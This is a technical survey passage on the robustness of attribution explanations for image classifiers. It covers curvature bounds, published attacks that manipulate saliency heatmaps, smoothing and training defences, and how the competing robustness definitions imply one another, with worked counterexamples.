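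With many features, a surface can bend by a different amount in each direction. The principal curvatures measure the bending in its main directions. Let $\lambda_{\max}$ be the one with the largest absolute value, and let $d_g(p, p_0)$ be the length of the shortest path between two points along the surface. Dombrowski and colleagues proved that the normalised gradient $h$ satisfies

$$\|h(p) - h(p_0)\| \le |\lambda_{\max}|\,d_g(p,p_0) \le \beta C\,d_g(p,p_0)$$

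The theorem has three conditions. The network must use Softplus activations. The part of the surface within a chosen radius of $p$ must be connected, so that a path exists. The gradient must have at least some fixed length $c > 0$ on that part, which rules out the flat regions where normalisation fails.

The proof first bounds the size of the network's Hessian. Each second derivative of a Softplus layer carries a factor β, so this size is at most β times a constant that depends on the weights. Curvature equals the part of the Hessian that acts along the surface, divided by the length of the gradient. Since that length is at least $c$, the curvature is at most β times another constant, $C$. The gradient turns along the path at a rate no greater than the largest curvature, so multiplying that curvature by the length of the path gives the bound.

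The result explains why a smaller β helps, but the limit it gives is usually too large to be useful. The constant for the Hessian is a sum with one term for each layer, and each term is a product of weight-matrix norms, some of them squared. For ten layers whose matrices each have a norm of 10, the largest term is $10^{20}$. For a ReLU network, β is infinite, so the result gives no limit.

The distance $d_g$ is also a difficulty, because two images can be almost identical but far apart along the surface, like two points on either side of a hairpin bend. Dombrowski and colleagues give this as one reason why very similar inputs can have drastically different explanations. Turning the theorem into a similarity guarantee within an input radius δ would also require a limit on the length of the path along the surface.

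The theorem also applies only to inputs with the same score. Noppel and Wressnegger classify it as a similarity guarantee for nearby inputs with the same predicted class, but a constant score is a much narrower condition. If an image's score drops from 0.99 to 0.98, its predicted class stays the same but the theorem no longer covers it. Even the manipulated images in the theorem's original paper keep the score only approximately constant.

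### The attacks that exposed the problem

The theory followed experiments in which attackers searched directly for the worst input. Ghorbani and colleagues wrote this search as an optimisation problem in which the attacker looks for the image change that most alters the explanation, without changing any pixel value by more than a fixed limit or changing the predicted label. They measured the alteration in three ways, each of which gives a different attack. The first attack lowers the importance of the k features originally ranked highest. The second moves the heatmap's centre of mass as far as possible, which they chose because this centre often catches a viewer's attention. The third concentrates importance in a region the attacker chooses.

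All three attacks run for 300 steps. In each step, the program computes how changing each pixel would affect the chosen measure, moves every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the measure, and cuts off any change beyond the limit. It then returns the most altered explanation among the images that kept their label. The baseline moves each pixel up or down at random by the full limit.

This search is difficult on ReLU networks because their gradient is constant except at the kinks, so its derivative is zero and gives the search no direction to follow. The attackers replaced ReLU with Softplus during the search, then tested the resulting image on the original network, where the attack still worked. The smoothing that a defender uses to obtain a Lipschitz constant therefore also provides the derivative an attacker needs.

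Ghorbani and colleagues tested 512 correctly classified ImageNet photographs on SqueezeNet, a compact image classifier, and trained a small network on CIFAR-10. They attacked plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, which passes importance backwards through the network relative to a reference input. In the published examples, each pixel value could change by at most 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The predicted labels stayed the same, but the heatmaps moved to parts of the image that a person would not consider important.

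They also attacked influence functions, which score training examples instead of input features. They retrained the last layer of an Inception network on 1,000 images to tell roses from sunflowers, reaching 97.5% accuracy. They then took a single computed step meant to reduce the influence of the three most influential training images, and found these explanations similarly vulnerable. The three constraints apply unchanged, because an influence explanation is also a list of numbers.

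Dombrowski and colleagues set a harder task, a targeted attack. For each test they drew two random ImageNet photographs, used the explanation of one as the target $h^t$, and changed the other to minimise

$$\|h(x') - h^t\|^2 + \lambda\,\|s(x') - s(x)\|^2$$

In this formula, $s$ stands for the network's scores for all the classes. The first term pulls the explanation towards the target, the second keeps the scores close to their original values, and λ sets the balance between them. The search ran on 100 images for each of six explanation methods, including plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the score back through the network layer by layer. For most methods the search used Softplus with β rising from 10 to 100, and it took 500 to 1,500 steps on the main network, VGG-16.

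No image changed class, and the median change in the network's output was around 0.001 for every method. Three measures of similarity showed that the new explanations closely resembled their targets and the manipulated photographs closely resembled the originals. In one demonstration, the heatmap of a photograph spelled out "this explanation was manipulated". Attacks on plain gradients succeeded about as well on three other network designs, and an attack on LRP also worked on CIFAR-10. Sarpong and Commey describe such manipulation as well documented.

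A successful attack rules out every ε smaller than the change it causes, as a bad score from random sampling does, but it doesn't establish which ε would hold. A successful targeted attack is more damaging than an untargeted one that changes the explanation by the same amount, because it shows that the attacker can steer the explanation toward a chosen result.

### Smoothing the explanation and leaving the model alone

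The curvature result suggests an easy remedy, which Dombrowski and colleagues call β-smoothing. The developer keeps the original network for predictions but replaces every ReLU with a Softplus with a small β, around 1, when computing explanations. As β fell, the explanations of manipulated images returned to their original form for all the explanation methods tested.

An attacker who knows about the smoothing can attack the smoothed explanation directly. In 100 such targeted attacks on each method, with β set to 0.8, the explanations resembled their targets less than before, although the changes to the images were as large or larger. SmoothGrad gave about the same protection, but it needs a pass through the network for every noisy copy, while β-smoothing needs only one.

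The two remedies are closely related. Averaging the ReLU neuron's gradient over noisy copies of the input gives the probability that the noisy input is positive, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as the input increases. Dombrowski and colleagues proved that, for a particular noise distribution, this average exactly equals the Softplus gradient. For β = 8, that distribution resembles a normal distribution with a standard deviation of about 0.22. The proof covers only one layer, though the two remedies also produce similar-looking heatmaps for deeper networks.

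A smoothed explanation describes a slightly different network from the one that made the prediction. At an input of −1, a ReLU neuron has a gradient of 0, but a Softplus neuron with β = 1 has a gradient of 0.27. The explanation would therefore give some importance to a feature that has no local effect.

Swapping activations is also less useful for newer architectures. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* notes that vision transformers already use GELU, a smooth activation function, so the benefit of further smoothing is unclear.

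### Training for low curvature

The alternative is to train a model whose gradients change slowly. Developers can add a curvature penalty to the training loss, but computing it requires second derivatives or estimates of them, which makes training about four times as slow. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* proposes raising the learning rate of ordinary stochastic gradient descent to get a similar effect with almost no slowdown.

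The learning rate η sets how far each training step moves the model's weights. Near the bottom of a valley in the model's error with curvature $a$, each step multiplies the distance from the bottom by $1 - \eta a$. If $\eta a$ exceeds 2, every step overshoots by more than the last, and training leaves the valley. A learning rate of 0.01 can settle in valleys with a curvature below 200, but a rate of 0.1 can settle only where the curvature is below 20. Large steps therefore favour models whose error changes gently as the weights change.

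Explanations depend on how the model responds to its inputs, so we need to relate changes in the weights to changes in the input. The first layer of a network multiplies the input $x$ by a matrix $W$. Changing the input by $\Delta$ changes the product by $W\Delta$, and so does adding $W\Delta x^\top/\|x\|^2$ to $W$ with $x$ fixed. A model that tolerates small changes to its weights must therefore also tolerate some changes to its input.

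The paper's first proposition is that if two models have learning rates $\eta_1 < \eta_2$, the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian is, on average and approximately, no larger for the model with the higher rate. The proposition assumes that training has almost converged, that the error is twice differentiable in both weights and inputs, and that a certain ratio does not fall as the learning rate rises. This ratio compares the size of each layer's input with the size of the layer's weights and with the input's sensitivity to changes in the image.

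These assumptions leave the proposition far from a worst-case limit. It assumes the network is twice differentiable, but ReLU networks are not twice differentiable at their kinks. It compares averages over the randomness of training, so it gives no K or ε for any particular model or image. It also concerns the gradient of the log-probability, whereas most explanation software uses the gradient of the class score.

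The researchers compared several ways to train ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They recorded each model's accuracy, its training time and how far an attack could move its gradient attributions. The higher learning rate made the attributions more robust, with competitive accuracy and little extra training time. The explicit curvature penalty gave the highest accuracy but took roughly four times as long. Adversarial training and sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for flat regions of the loss by pairing a step up with a step down, were similarly slow because each needs a second backward pass. The higher learning rate therefore offers a good balance of robustness, accuracy and speed, but a developer who can accept slower training may still prefer an explicit penalty.

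Explanations based on attention often did not show these gains. A transformer divides an image into patches, and each patch collects information from the others according to a set of attention weights. People often read these weights as an attribution. The softmax function makes the weights positive and makes them add up to 1, so two sets of weights are never more than 1.41 apart. Attention weights therefore meet similarity automatically, like the ReLU gradient, but with an ε too large to be useful.

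An attack can come closer to that maximum when the attention weights can become more concentrated. Entropy measures how evenly the weight is spread. It is highest when all patches have equal weight and zero when one patch has all of it. If a layer could produce only equal weights, no attack could change them, but if it can put all the weight on one patch, an attack might move all of it to another. The second proposition shows that the largest possible change grows as the lowest attainable entropy falls. A higher learning rate enlarges the weight matrices that produce the attention, which lowers this minimum exponentially, so the training that steadies the gradients can make the attention weights less stable.

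The proposition counts every set of attention weights above the entropy minimum as reachable, however much the image would have to change to produce it. It therefore shows how far an attacker could move the weights in principle, but not whether a small change to the image could move them that far. The experiments provide some evidence on this question. With softmax attention, the methods that protect gradient attributions did not reliably protect attention weights and sometimes made them less robust.

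To test whether softmax was the cause, the researchers replaced it in ViT-B/16 with kernelised attention, which computes the weights without forcing them to add up to 1. With this change, the higher learning rate improved the robustness of attention-based attributions too. They present the replacement as a controlled check of their explanation, not as a finished remedy. Weights with no fixed total bring back the problem of scale, because a model can appear more robust merely by producing smaller numbers. Any comparison with softmax attention must normalise the weights first.

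## Which pairs of inputs should share an explanation

A limit on how far two explanations may differ is only half of a definition. The other half states which pairs of inputs the limit covers. Noppel and Wressnegger call this half the restriction, and two restrictions are in common use:

- Local: $d_X(x, x') \le \delta$
- Same-class: $F(x) = F(x')$

The constraint must hold only for pairs of inputs that meet the restriction. Other pairs are exempt, and their two explanations may even be opposites. With δ = 0.1, for example, the local restriction exempts two photographs that are 0.11 apart. A definition that uses both restrictions applies only to pairs that are close together and have the same predicted class. A system is robust around an input $x$ if the constraint holds for every pair $(x, x')$ that meets the restriction, and robust everywhere if it is robust around every input.

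The local restriction is easy to justify, though the same-class restriction needs more defence. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argue that an explanation is valid around a point only if it stays roughly constant nearby, a condition that doesn't constrain explanations of distant inputs. The Lipschitz constraint can apply to all pairs of inputs because the difference it allows between explanations grows with the distance between the inputs. Without a local restriction, the similarity constraint would require nearly the same heatmap for every photograph.

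### Does a new class make a new question?

Noppel and Wressnegger defend it with two nearby images that a model labels "dog" and "cat". Their argument has three premises:

1. An explanation answers the question of why the model chose this class.
2. When the class changes, the question changes from "Why is this a dog?" to "Why is this a cat?"
3. Different questions can have very different answers, however similar the images are.

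A large change in the explanation is then legitimate whenever the class changes, and a definition shouldn't count it as a failure.

A gradient explanation can jump at the boundary between two classes. Suppose a classifier reduces each image to two measurements, muzzle length $x_1$ and ear height $x_2$, and gives "dog" the score $3x_1 + x_2$ and "cat" the score $x_1 + 3x_2$. It labels (0.51, 0.49) a dog and (0.49, 0.51) a cat, although the two inputs are only 0.03 apart. The gradient of the winning score jumps from (3, 1) to (1, 3), a distance of 0.89 after both are scaled to unit length. Both scores are linear, so the model responds to the measurements in the same way on each side of the boundary, and the whole jump comes from switching to the other class's score.

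But the explained class doesn't have to switch, because Gradients, Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP can all explain whichever class the user picks. A user can ask "Why dog?" about both images, and in the example the answer is (3, 1) both times.

The user can also choose what to compare the class with. *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) distinguishes the question "Why P?" from "Why P, rather than Q?" For two classes, *DiffGradCAM* (2025) answers the second question by explaining the difference between their scores. Swapping the classes only reverses the sign of each attribution, because "Why dog rather than cat?" and "Why cat rather than dog?" concern the same evidence.

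| Explained quantity | Gradient at the dog image | Gradient at the cat image | Distance after normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of the predicted class | (3, 1) | (1, 3) | 0.89 |
| Score of "dog" | (3, 1) | (3, 1) | 0 |
| Predicted class minus the other class | (2, −2) | (−2, 2) | 2 |
| The same, with absolute values | (2, 2) | (2, 2) | 0 |

The jump can therefore be anything from zero to the largest possible distance, depending on which quantity the method explains. Researchers haven't agreed on which quantity to use. Ghorbani and colleagues explain the predicted class's raw score, before the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) favours the probabilities, and *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) agrees that they better show why the model predicted one class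 rather than the others. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) uses the difference between two raw scores and keeps the signs, so a concept can count for or against the predicted class.

With more than two classes, the question an explanation answers can change while the predicted class stays the same. One version of DiffGradCAM compares the predicted class with its strongest rival. If a small change to a dog photograph makes "fox" the runner-up instead of "cat", the question becomes "Why a dog rather than a fox?", and the explanation can change abruptly. By the same argument, this change is as legitimate as one that occurs when the prediction switches from dog to cat, but the same-class restriction doesn't exempt it.

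What remains of the argument is a narrower claim. A system that displays the explanation of the predicted class will show a jump at the boundary, and that jump need not be a fault. It doesn't follow that every jump there is acceptable. Write $h_c$ for the explanation of class $c$, and let $x$ be the dog image and $x'$ the cat image. The triangle inequality gives

$$\|h_{\text{dog}}(x) - h_{\text{cat}}(x')\| \le \|h_{\text{dog}}(x) - h_{\text{cat}}(x)\| + \|h_{\text{cat}}(x) - h_{\text{cat}}(x')\|$$

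The argument justifies a difference between the "dog" and "cat" explanations of a single image (0.89 in the example), but not one between the "cat" explanations of two nearly identical images (0 in the example). Instead of exempting pairs on opposite sides of the decision boundary, a definition could hold the class fixed and limit how much its explanation changes across the boundary. The argument also doesn't justify exempting explanations that don't depend on a class, such as attention weights.

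### Requiring similar outputs

A model can respond very differently to two inputs of the same class. Kiourti and colleagues therefore count inputs as similar only if the model's outputs are similar too. They criticise existing measures for assuming that the model treats visually or numerically close inputs alike, that the training data shows what an input's neighbours look like, or that small changes don't change the output. In one of their examples, random noise of up to 0.05 per pixel value made the model misclassify about half of the noisy copies, and noise of up to 0.06 made it misclassify 85%.

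Their definition uses $s_y$, the raw score of the class $y$ that the model predicts for $x$. An input $x'$ is similar to $x$ if

$$|s_y(x) - s_y(x')| \le \tau \quad\text{and}\quad \|x - x'\|_2 \le \delta$$

where τ is the largest allowed change in the score. They also require $x'$ to keep the class $y$, although the formula omits this. The condition is weaker than it looks because the other classes' scores are free to move. Suppose that "dog" keeps a score of 5 while "cat", the only other class, rises from 0 to 4.9. The two inputs count as similar even with τ = 0, yet the probability of "dog" has dropped from 0.99 to 0.52.

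The robustness score is the average change in the explanation over similar inputs:

$$\text{OSR}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\,\|h(x) - h(x')\|_2$$

A method passes output similarity-based robustness (OSR) at $x$ if its score is at most ε. Because the score is an average, it can hide a rare but drastic change. It also doesn't normalise the attributions.

Kiourti and colleagues produce similar inputs with a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator makes images and a discriminator classifies images as real or generated. The "real" images are about 1,500 copies of $x$, so the generator learns to make near-copies. One extra term in the generator's training loss keeps the images in class $y$, and another controls the score. Each input needs its own GAN, which takes about 46 seconds to train for a CIFAR-10 image and three minutes for a chest X-ray.

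As printed, the term that controls the score works against the definition. It penalises an image whose score has dropped by less than τ, including one whose score is unchanged, and the penalty falls to zero once the drop reaches τ. Kiourti and colleagues report that their generated images nevertheless stayed within the limit. But they deliberately chose a high τ, which is 5 in the images they show. If the other scores stay fixed, a drop of 5 divides the odds of the predicted class by about 148, which lowers a probability of 0.999 to 0.87.

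### Is the method or the network at fault?

Kiourti and colleagues claim that, under older measures, attribution methods score poorly because of weaknesses in the network. To test this, they trained a good and a bad model on each of three image collections (MNIST, CIFAR-10 and chest X-rays). The bad models trained for only one or two passes through the data and reached 57% to 77% accuracy, compared with 84% to 99% for the good ones.

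One older measure, which compares the attribution of $x$ with the attributions of nearby training examples in the same class, ranked the methods differently for good and bad models. On CIFAR-10, it ranked Integrated Gradients last for the good model but fourth for the bad one. On the X-rays, guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values as it passes back through the network, fell from third place to last. OSR ranked the methods in the same order for both models.

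Kiourti and colleagues are right that a bad result on the older measure doesn't show whether the method or the network is at fault. Ghorbani and colleagues had already drawn this distinction about their own attacks and blamed the network.

However, requiring similar outputs doesn't remove the network's influence. Ghorbani and colleagues' attacks barely changed the network's confidence, and Dombrowski and colleagues kept the outputs for all classes nearly constant, yet the explanations still changed drastically because of the network's curvature. In the ReLU example with two features, the normalised gradient also jumps by 0.77 between inputs with exactly the same score. The gradient is correct at both inputs, but a worst-case definition based on output similarity would count the jump as a failure. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) also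 connects explanations to the network, reporting that networks more robust to adversarial attacks have more interpretable gradient heatmaps.

The steady ranking may not be due to the condition on outputs. OSR and the older measure also take their neighbours from different sources, and either difference could have steadied the order. The scale of the attributions could have done so too, because a method with consistently small scores would look robust on any model. A fairer test would normalise the attributions and use the same source of neighbours with and without the output condition.

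### Dividing by the change in the model

Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, also object that existing measures ignore the model's behaviour. They trained a small network on a two-class toy data set and made slightly altered copies of one point. The network put every copy in the same class, but its internal representations of some copies were far from the original's and close to those of the other class. They argue that explanations should vary when the model's behaviour does.

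Their remedy, relative stability, keeps both the local and the same-class restrictions but changes the denominator. Each of its three versions divides the relative change in the explanation, $\|(h(x)-h(x'))/h(x)\|$, by one of the quantities below and takes the largest ratio among the nearby inputs. The division by $h(x)$ is done feature by feature. Higher values mean less stability, despite the name.

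| Measure | Divides by |
|---|---|
| Relative input stability | Relative change in the input, $\|(x-x')/x\|$ |
| Relative representation stability | Relative change in a hidden layer's output, $\|(L(x)-L(x'))/L(x)\|$ |
| Relative output stability | Absolute change in the raw class scores, $\|s(x)-s(x')\|$ |

Suppose the input changes by 1%, the explanation by 50% and the hidden layer by 40%. Relative input stability is 50, which looks high, but relative representation stability is only 1.25, because the explanation changed about as much as the hidden layer did. If the hidden layer had changed by just 0.1%, relative representation stability would be 500.

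Relative changes can be misleading when attributions are near zero. If an attribution changes from (0.9, 0.001) to (0.9, 0.011), the second entry changes by 1,000%, although no reader of the heatmap would notice. If any entry starts at exactly zero, its relative change is undefined. Agarwal and colleagues set a minimum value for the ratio's denominator, but this doesn't help with zeros in the explanation. The measures also rate a correct gradient as unstable at a ReLU kink, where the gradient jumps but the hidden layers and the scores don't. All three ratios therefore grow as the inputs get closer, until the denominator reaches its minimum.

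Agarwal and colleagues also give a proof that relative input stability is at most $\lambda L_1$ times relative representation stability, where $L_1$ is the hidden layer's Lipschitz constant and λ is the length of the hidden layer's output divided by the length of the input. A layer that divides every input by 10 is a counterexample. Relative changes in the layer equal those in the input, so the two measures are equal, but $L_1$ and λ are both 0.1, so the bound would require relative input stability to be at most a hundredth of relative representation stability. Their derivation in fact leads to the inverse ratio, input length divided by output length. Even the corrected bound holds only if relative change is computed by dividing by the length of the whole vector. If each component's change is divided by that component instead, a single component near zero can make the result huge. Their experiments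 found no violations of the printed bound, which was on average 233% above the measured values.

Those experiments tested six explanation methods and a random control on three tabular data sets, with 50 altered copies of each of 100 test points. SmoothGrad was the most stable by the representation and output measures, 12.7% better than the other methods on average. In Kiourti and colleagues' tests, it came second for robustness but had the lowest faithfulness. Relative input stability always had a lower median than the other two measures, but this means little because the three divide by different quantities.

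Later work has kept the same-class condition. *From Movements to Metrics* (2024) applies the three measures to a model that recognises human activities from skeleton movements, and calculates relative input stability separately for joints, bones and velocities.

*Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) mentions another idea, that an explanation is stable if it barely changes when unimportant features change slightly. This further restricts the comparison by excluding pairs that differ in an important feature. But applying it requires already knowing which features are important, which is what the explanation is supposed to reveal.

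### Inputs unlike any real data

Both the local and the same-class restrictions allow inputs that would never occur in practice. For example, a small change to a census record can produce a married five-year-old. Agarwal and colleagues try to keep such cases rare by redrawing each yes-or-no feature with only a 3% chance of a "yes".

One reason to exclude unrealistic inputs is that training does little to make a model behave sensibly on them. Noppel and Wressnegger describe a method based on this idea, tangent space projection, by Anders and colleagues. It assumes that real data lies on a thin surface within the space of possible inputs and removes the part of an explanation that points away from that surface.

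For example, suppose $x_2$ is 0 in all real data and the model's score is $x_1(1 + 50x_2)$. The gradient at a real input is $(1, 50x_1)$, so its second component varies widely with $x_1$ even though $x_2$ is constant. Projection removes this component and leaves (1, 0) for every real input. But an attacker can submit (0.1, 0.02), which never occurs in real data, and the projected gradient there doubles to (2, 0).

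Excluding unrealistic inputs makes sense for accidental changes, but an attacker can exploit the exclusion unless the system detects and rejects such inputs. The excluded inputs can still affect the explanations of real ones, because LIME and SHAP explain an image using the model's scores for masked, unrealistic versions of it.

The set of realistic photographs is also hard to use in practice, because nobody has a formula for it. A computer can check whether two inputs are within δ of each other or have the same predicted class, but a GAN's discriminator can only estimate whether an image is realistic, and the estimate may be wrong for exactly the images an attacker would choose.

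## How the definitions imply one another

Each definition of robustness combines a constraint (equality, the Lipschitz limit or similarity) with a restriction (local, same-class, both or neither), which makes twelve definitions. Noppel and Wressnegger ordered them by strength in 2024, and Noppel revised the proofs in his dissertation. One definition implies another if every system (a model together with an explanation method) that meets the first also meets the second.

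Published work uses five of the twelve. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues, 2020) defines the Lipschitz limit twice, once for inputs within δ of $x$ and once for all inputs. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that SmoothGrad and C-LIME, a variant of LIME that adds random noise to the input, satisfy the limit for all inputs. *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* (2019) studies regions in which a network is exactly linear, so its gradient is constant. *Certified $\ell_2$ Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) guarantees a minimum cosine similarity between the explanation at $x$ and that at any input within δ of $x$. Noppel also counts work by Carbone and colleagues as local similarity.

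| Pairs covered | Equality | Lipschitz | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | – | Wang and colleagues; *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* | – |
| Local | *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* | Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola; Wang and colleagues | Levine and colleagues; Carbone and colleagues; *Certified $\ell_2$ Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* |
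| Same-class | – | – | – |
| Local and same-class | – | – | Dombrowski and colleagues; Ivankay and colleagues; Sarkar and colleagues |

The proofs below set the scaling factor γ to 1, except where they discuss γ, and use the same K, δ, ε and two distance measures throughout.

### Two general rules

The first rule is that a stronger constraint gives a stronger definition. If two explanations are equal, the distance between them is 0, which is within any ε and within K times any distance. So in every row of the table, equality implies both of the other constraints.

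The second rule is that covering more pairs also makes a definition stronger. A constraint that holds for all pairs holds for close pairs and for same-class pairs, and a constraint that holds for either of these groups holds for pairs that are both close and in the same class. So in every column the top definition implies the three below it, and the local and same-class definitions each imply the one at the bottom.

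The same reasoning applies to definitions that differ only in their parameter values. A system that meets the Lipschitz limit with K = 5 also meets it with K = 10, and a guarantee for a radius of 0.2 includes one for 0.1. We can also use this reasoning to compare papers that use different norms. The $L_\infty$ distance between two inputs is never larger than the $L_2$ distance, so a guarantee for every input within an $L_\infty$ distance of 0.01 covers every input within an $L_2$ distance of 0.01. A guarantee for an $L_2$ distance of 0.01 covers $L_\infty$ changes only up to a much smaller size, about 0.000026 for an image stored as 150,528 numbers.

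### Chaining short steps

Some local definitions turn out to be as strong as their unrestricted versions. Suppose that the Lipschitz limit holds for every pair of inputs within δ, and take two inputs $x$ and $x'$ at a larger distance $D$. Cut the straight line between them into $n$ equal steps, with $n$ large enough that each step is no longer than δ. The explanation changes by at most $KD/n$ on each step, so by the triangle inequality

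$$d_E(h(x), h(x')) \le n \cdot \frac{KD}{n} = KD$$

For example, if δ = 0.1 and K = 10, two inputs at a distance of 1 are ten steps apart. Each step changes the explanation by at most 1, so the total change is at most 10, which equals the unrestricted limit.

Every point on the line between two inputs must also be a valid input. This holds for images with pixel values between 0 and 1, because any blend of two such images is another one. Noppel requires only that between any two inputs there is a third whose distances to them add up to the distance between them, which isn't enough. In one counterexample, the inputs are all numbers strictly between 0 and 1 and all numbers strictly between 2 and 3. Any two of them have a third in between (0.7 lies between 0.5 and 2.5). Every input in the lower group has the explanation 0, every input in the upper group has the explanation 10, and δ = 1 and K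 = 1. No input in one group is within 1 of the other group, so the local limit holds, but the explanations of 0.5 and 2.5 differ by 10, which exceeds the unrestricted limit of 2. Noppel's proof uses a midpoint, and the midpoint of 0.5 and 2.5 is not in this set. The 2024 version also required the space of explanations to be convex, but the proof never needed this condition and the dissertation drops it.

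Equality can be chained under a weaker condition. If explanations are equal within every distance δ, and a continuous path of valid inputs joins $x$ to $x'$, then $x$ and $x'$ have the same explanation, because the path can be divided into steps no longer than δ, none of which changes the explanation. This holds however long the path is, whereas under the Lipschitz limit the bound on the change is K times the length of the path. The bound by Dombrowski and colleagues has this second form, with the path running along a surface of constant score.

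If local equality held everywhere for plain gradients, the gradient would be the same at every input, which is true only of a linear model. *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* avoids this consequence because its guarantee holds around individual inputs, each with its own radius.

Chaining also requires a measure of explanation distance that obeys the triangle inequality, which cosine distance does not. Top-k overlap does if it is measured as the share of the top k features that two attributions do not have in common, but the Lipschitz constraint then becomes so strict that all inputs must have the same top k features. The share can only be 0, 1/k, 2/k and so on, so two inputs closer than $1/(kK)$ must have the same top k features, and chaining extends this to all inputs.

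### What a free scaling factor does to the proof

Noppel and Wressnegger's own formulas let γ take a different positive value for every pair, and their proof that the local Lipschitz limit implies the unrestricted one then has a gap. For three inputs in a row, it adds up two inequalities:

$$\|h(x_1) - \gamma_1 h(x_2)\| \le K d_{12} \qquad \|h(x_2) - \gamma_2 h(x_3)\| \le K d_{23}$$

The triangle inequality can combine the two bounds only if $h(x_2)$ has the same factor in both. Multiplying the second bound by $\gamma_1$ makes the factors match, but it also changes that bound's limit to $\gamma_1 K d_{23}$. If $\gamma_1$ is 100, the second step may contribute 100 times as much as the proof assumes.

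The gap can't be repaired, because the result is false when γ is free. Take one-number inputs with δ = 1 and K = 1, and let

$$h(x) = \begin{cases} -100 & x < -1 \\ x & -1 \le x \le 1 \\ 100 & x > 1 \end{cases}$$

Two inputs with the same sign have explanations with the same sign, and some γ makes those explanations equal. Two inputs that are within 1 of each other but don't have the same sign both lie between −1 and 1, where the explanation changes exactly as much as the input. The local limit therefore holds around every input. The unrestricted limit fails for the inputs 2 and −2. It allows a difference of 4, but their explanations are 100 and −100, which no positive γ brings closer than 100.

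Equality is still transitive. If $h(x_1) = \gamma_1 h(x_2)$ and $h(x_2) = \gamma_2 h(x_3)$ with $\gamma_1, \gamma_2 > 0$, then $h(x_1) = \gamma_1\gamma_2 h(x_3)$, and $\gamma_1\gamma_2 > 0$.

### From a ratio to a fixed tolerance

The Lipschitz limit and similarity measure different things, but a local restriction connects them. If two inputs are within δ, the Lipschitz limit allows their explanations to differ by at most Kδ. Local Lipschitz therefore implies local similarity whenever

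$$\varepsilon \ge K\delta$$

The same holds with the same-class restriction added. In 2024, Noppel and Wressnegger's lemma printed the condition ε ≥ Kδ the wrong way round, as ε ≤ Kδ, although their proof and diagram had it right. The dissertation corrects it. The misprinted version fails for $h(x) = 10x$ with K = 10 and δ = 0.1, because it would allow ε = 0.5 but the explanations of 0 and 0.1 differ by 1.

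When ε ≥ Kδ, each of the other eleven definitions implies local same-class similarity, which is therefore the weakest definition in the table. It is also tied with local similarity for the most papers in a cell.

Wang and colleagues rely on this implication without stating it. They call a method vulnerable at $x$ if some input within δ of $x$ has the same prediction but a dissimilar explanation, which violates local same-class similarity. Their remedy, the Lipschitz limit, works only if Kδ is below the smallest difference that counts as dissimilar.

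SmoothGrad provably meets the unrestricted limit with $K \le 2F/\sigma^2$, where $F$ is the largest absolute value of the model's score and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. For a score between 0 and 1 and σ = 0.5, K is at most 8, so the explanation changes by at most 0.4 within a distance of δ = 0.05. The result applies to gradients before normalisation, so whether 0.4 is small depends on how long the gradients are. It also applies to the exact average over all possible noise, which the 50 noisy copies that people use in practice only estimate.

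*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* gives another constant for SmoothGrad and C-LIME, $G/(2\sigma)$, where $G$ is the largest size of the gradient. This constant doesn't depend on the number of input features. If size means Euclidean length, it is slightly too low. Two ReLU neurons can produce the score $|x|$, whose gradient is −1 or 1, so $G = 1$. SmoothGrad's explanation of this score rises at a rate of $0.80/\sigma$ at zero, but $G/(2\sigma)$ allows only $0.50/\sigma$. A constant of $0.80\,G/\sigma$ holds for every score, because the average absolute size of the noise in any one direction is $0.80\sigma$.

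Because SmoothGrad adds noise, a Lipschitz score makes its explanation Lipschitz too, but the same doesn't hold for the plain gradient. Wang and colleagues also state, as a separate theorem, that if the model's score is Lipschitz near $x$ with constant $L$, then the plain gradient is robust near $x$ with a K of the order of $L$. The ReLU neuron from the discussion of worst-case limits is a counterexample. Its output never changes faster than its input, but its gradient jumps at zero, so it isn't robust there for any K.

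Unrestricted Lipschitz would also imply unrestricted similarity, with ε = KD, if no two inputs were more than some distance $D$ apart. For images with 150,528 pixel values between 0 and 1, $D$ is 388 under the $L_2$ norm, so even K = 0.01 gives an ε of 3.9. This bound places no constraint on attributions of length 1, because two of them can never be more than 2 apart.

### Why the other implications fail

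One counterexample is enough to refute an implication. Each row below describes a system that takes a single number as input. Unless noted otherwise, every input has the same class.

| Holds | Fails | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz and similarity for all pairs (K = 1, ε = 1) | Equality, even for local same-class pairs | 0 below 0, then $x$, then 1 above 1 |
| Similarity for all pairs (ε = 1) | Lipschitz for any K, even for local same-class pairs | 0 for negative inputs, 1 for the rest |
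| Lipschitz for all pairs (K = 1) | Similarity, even for local same-class pairs (δ = 1, ε = 0.5) | $h(x) = x$ |
| Lipschitz for all pairs and local similarity (K = 1, δ = 1, ε = 1) | Same-class similarity | $h(x) = x$ |
| Same-class equality | Local Lipschitz and local similarity (δ = 1, K = 1, ε = 1) | 0 for negative inputs, which are dogs; 10 for the rest, which are cats |
| Local same-class equality (δ = 1) | Same-class Lipschitz and same-class similarity (K = 1, ε = 1) | 0 for dogs at or below 0; 5 for cats between 0 and 2; 10 for dogs at or above 2 |

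If the input space is convex, the two general rules, the two chaining results, the condition ε ≥ Kδ and these examples together determine which implications hold between each pair of definitions in the table.

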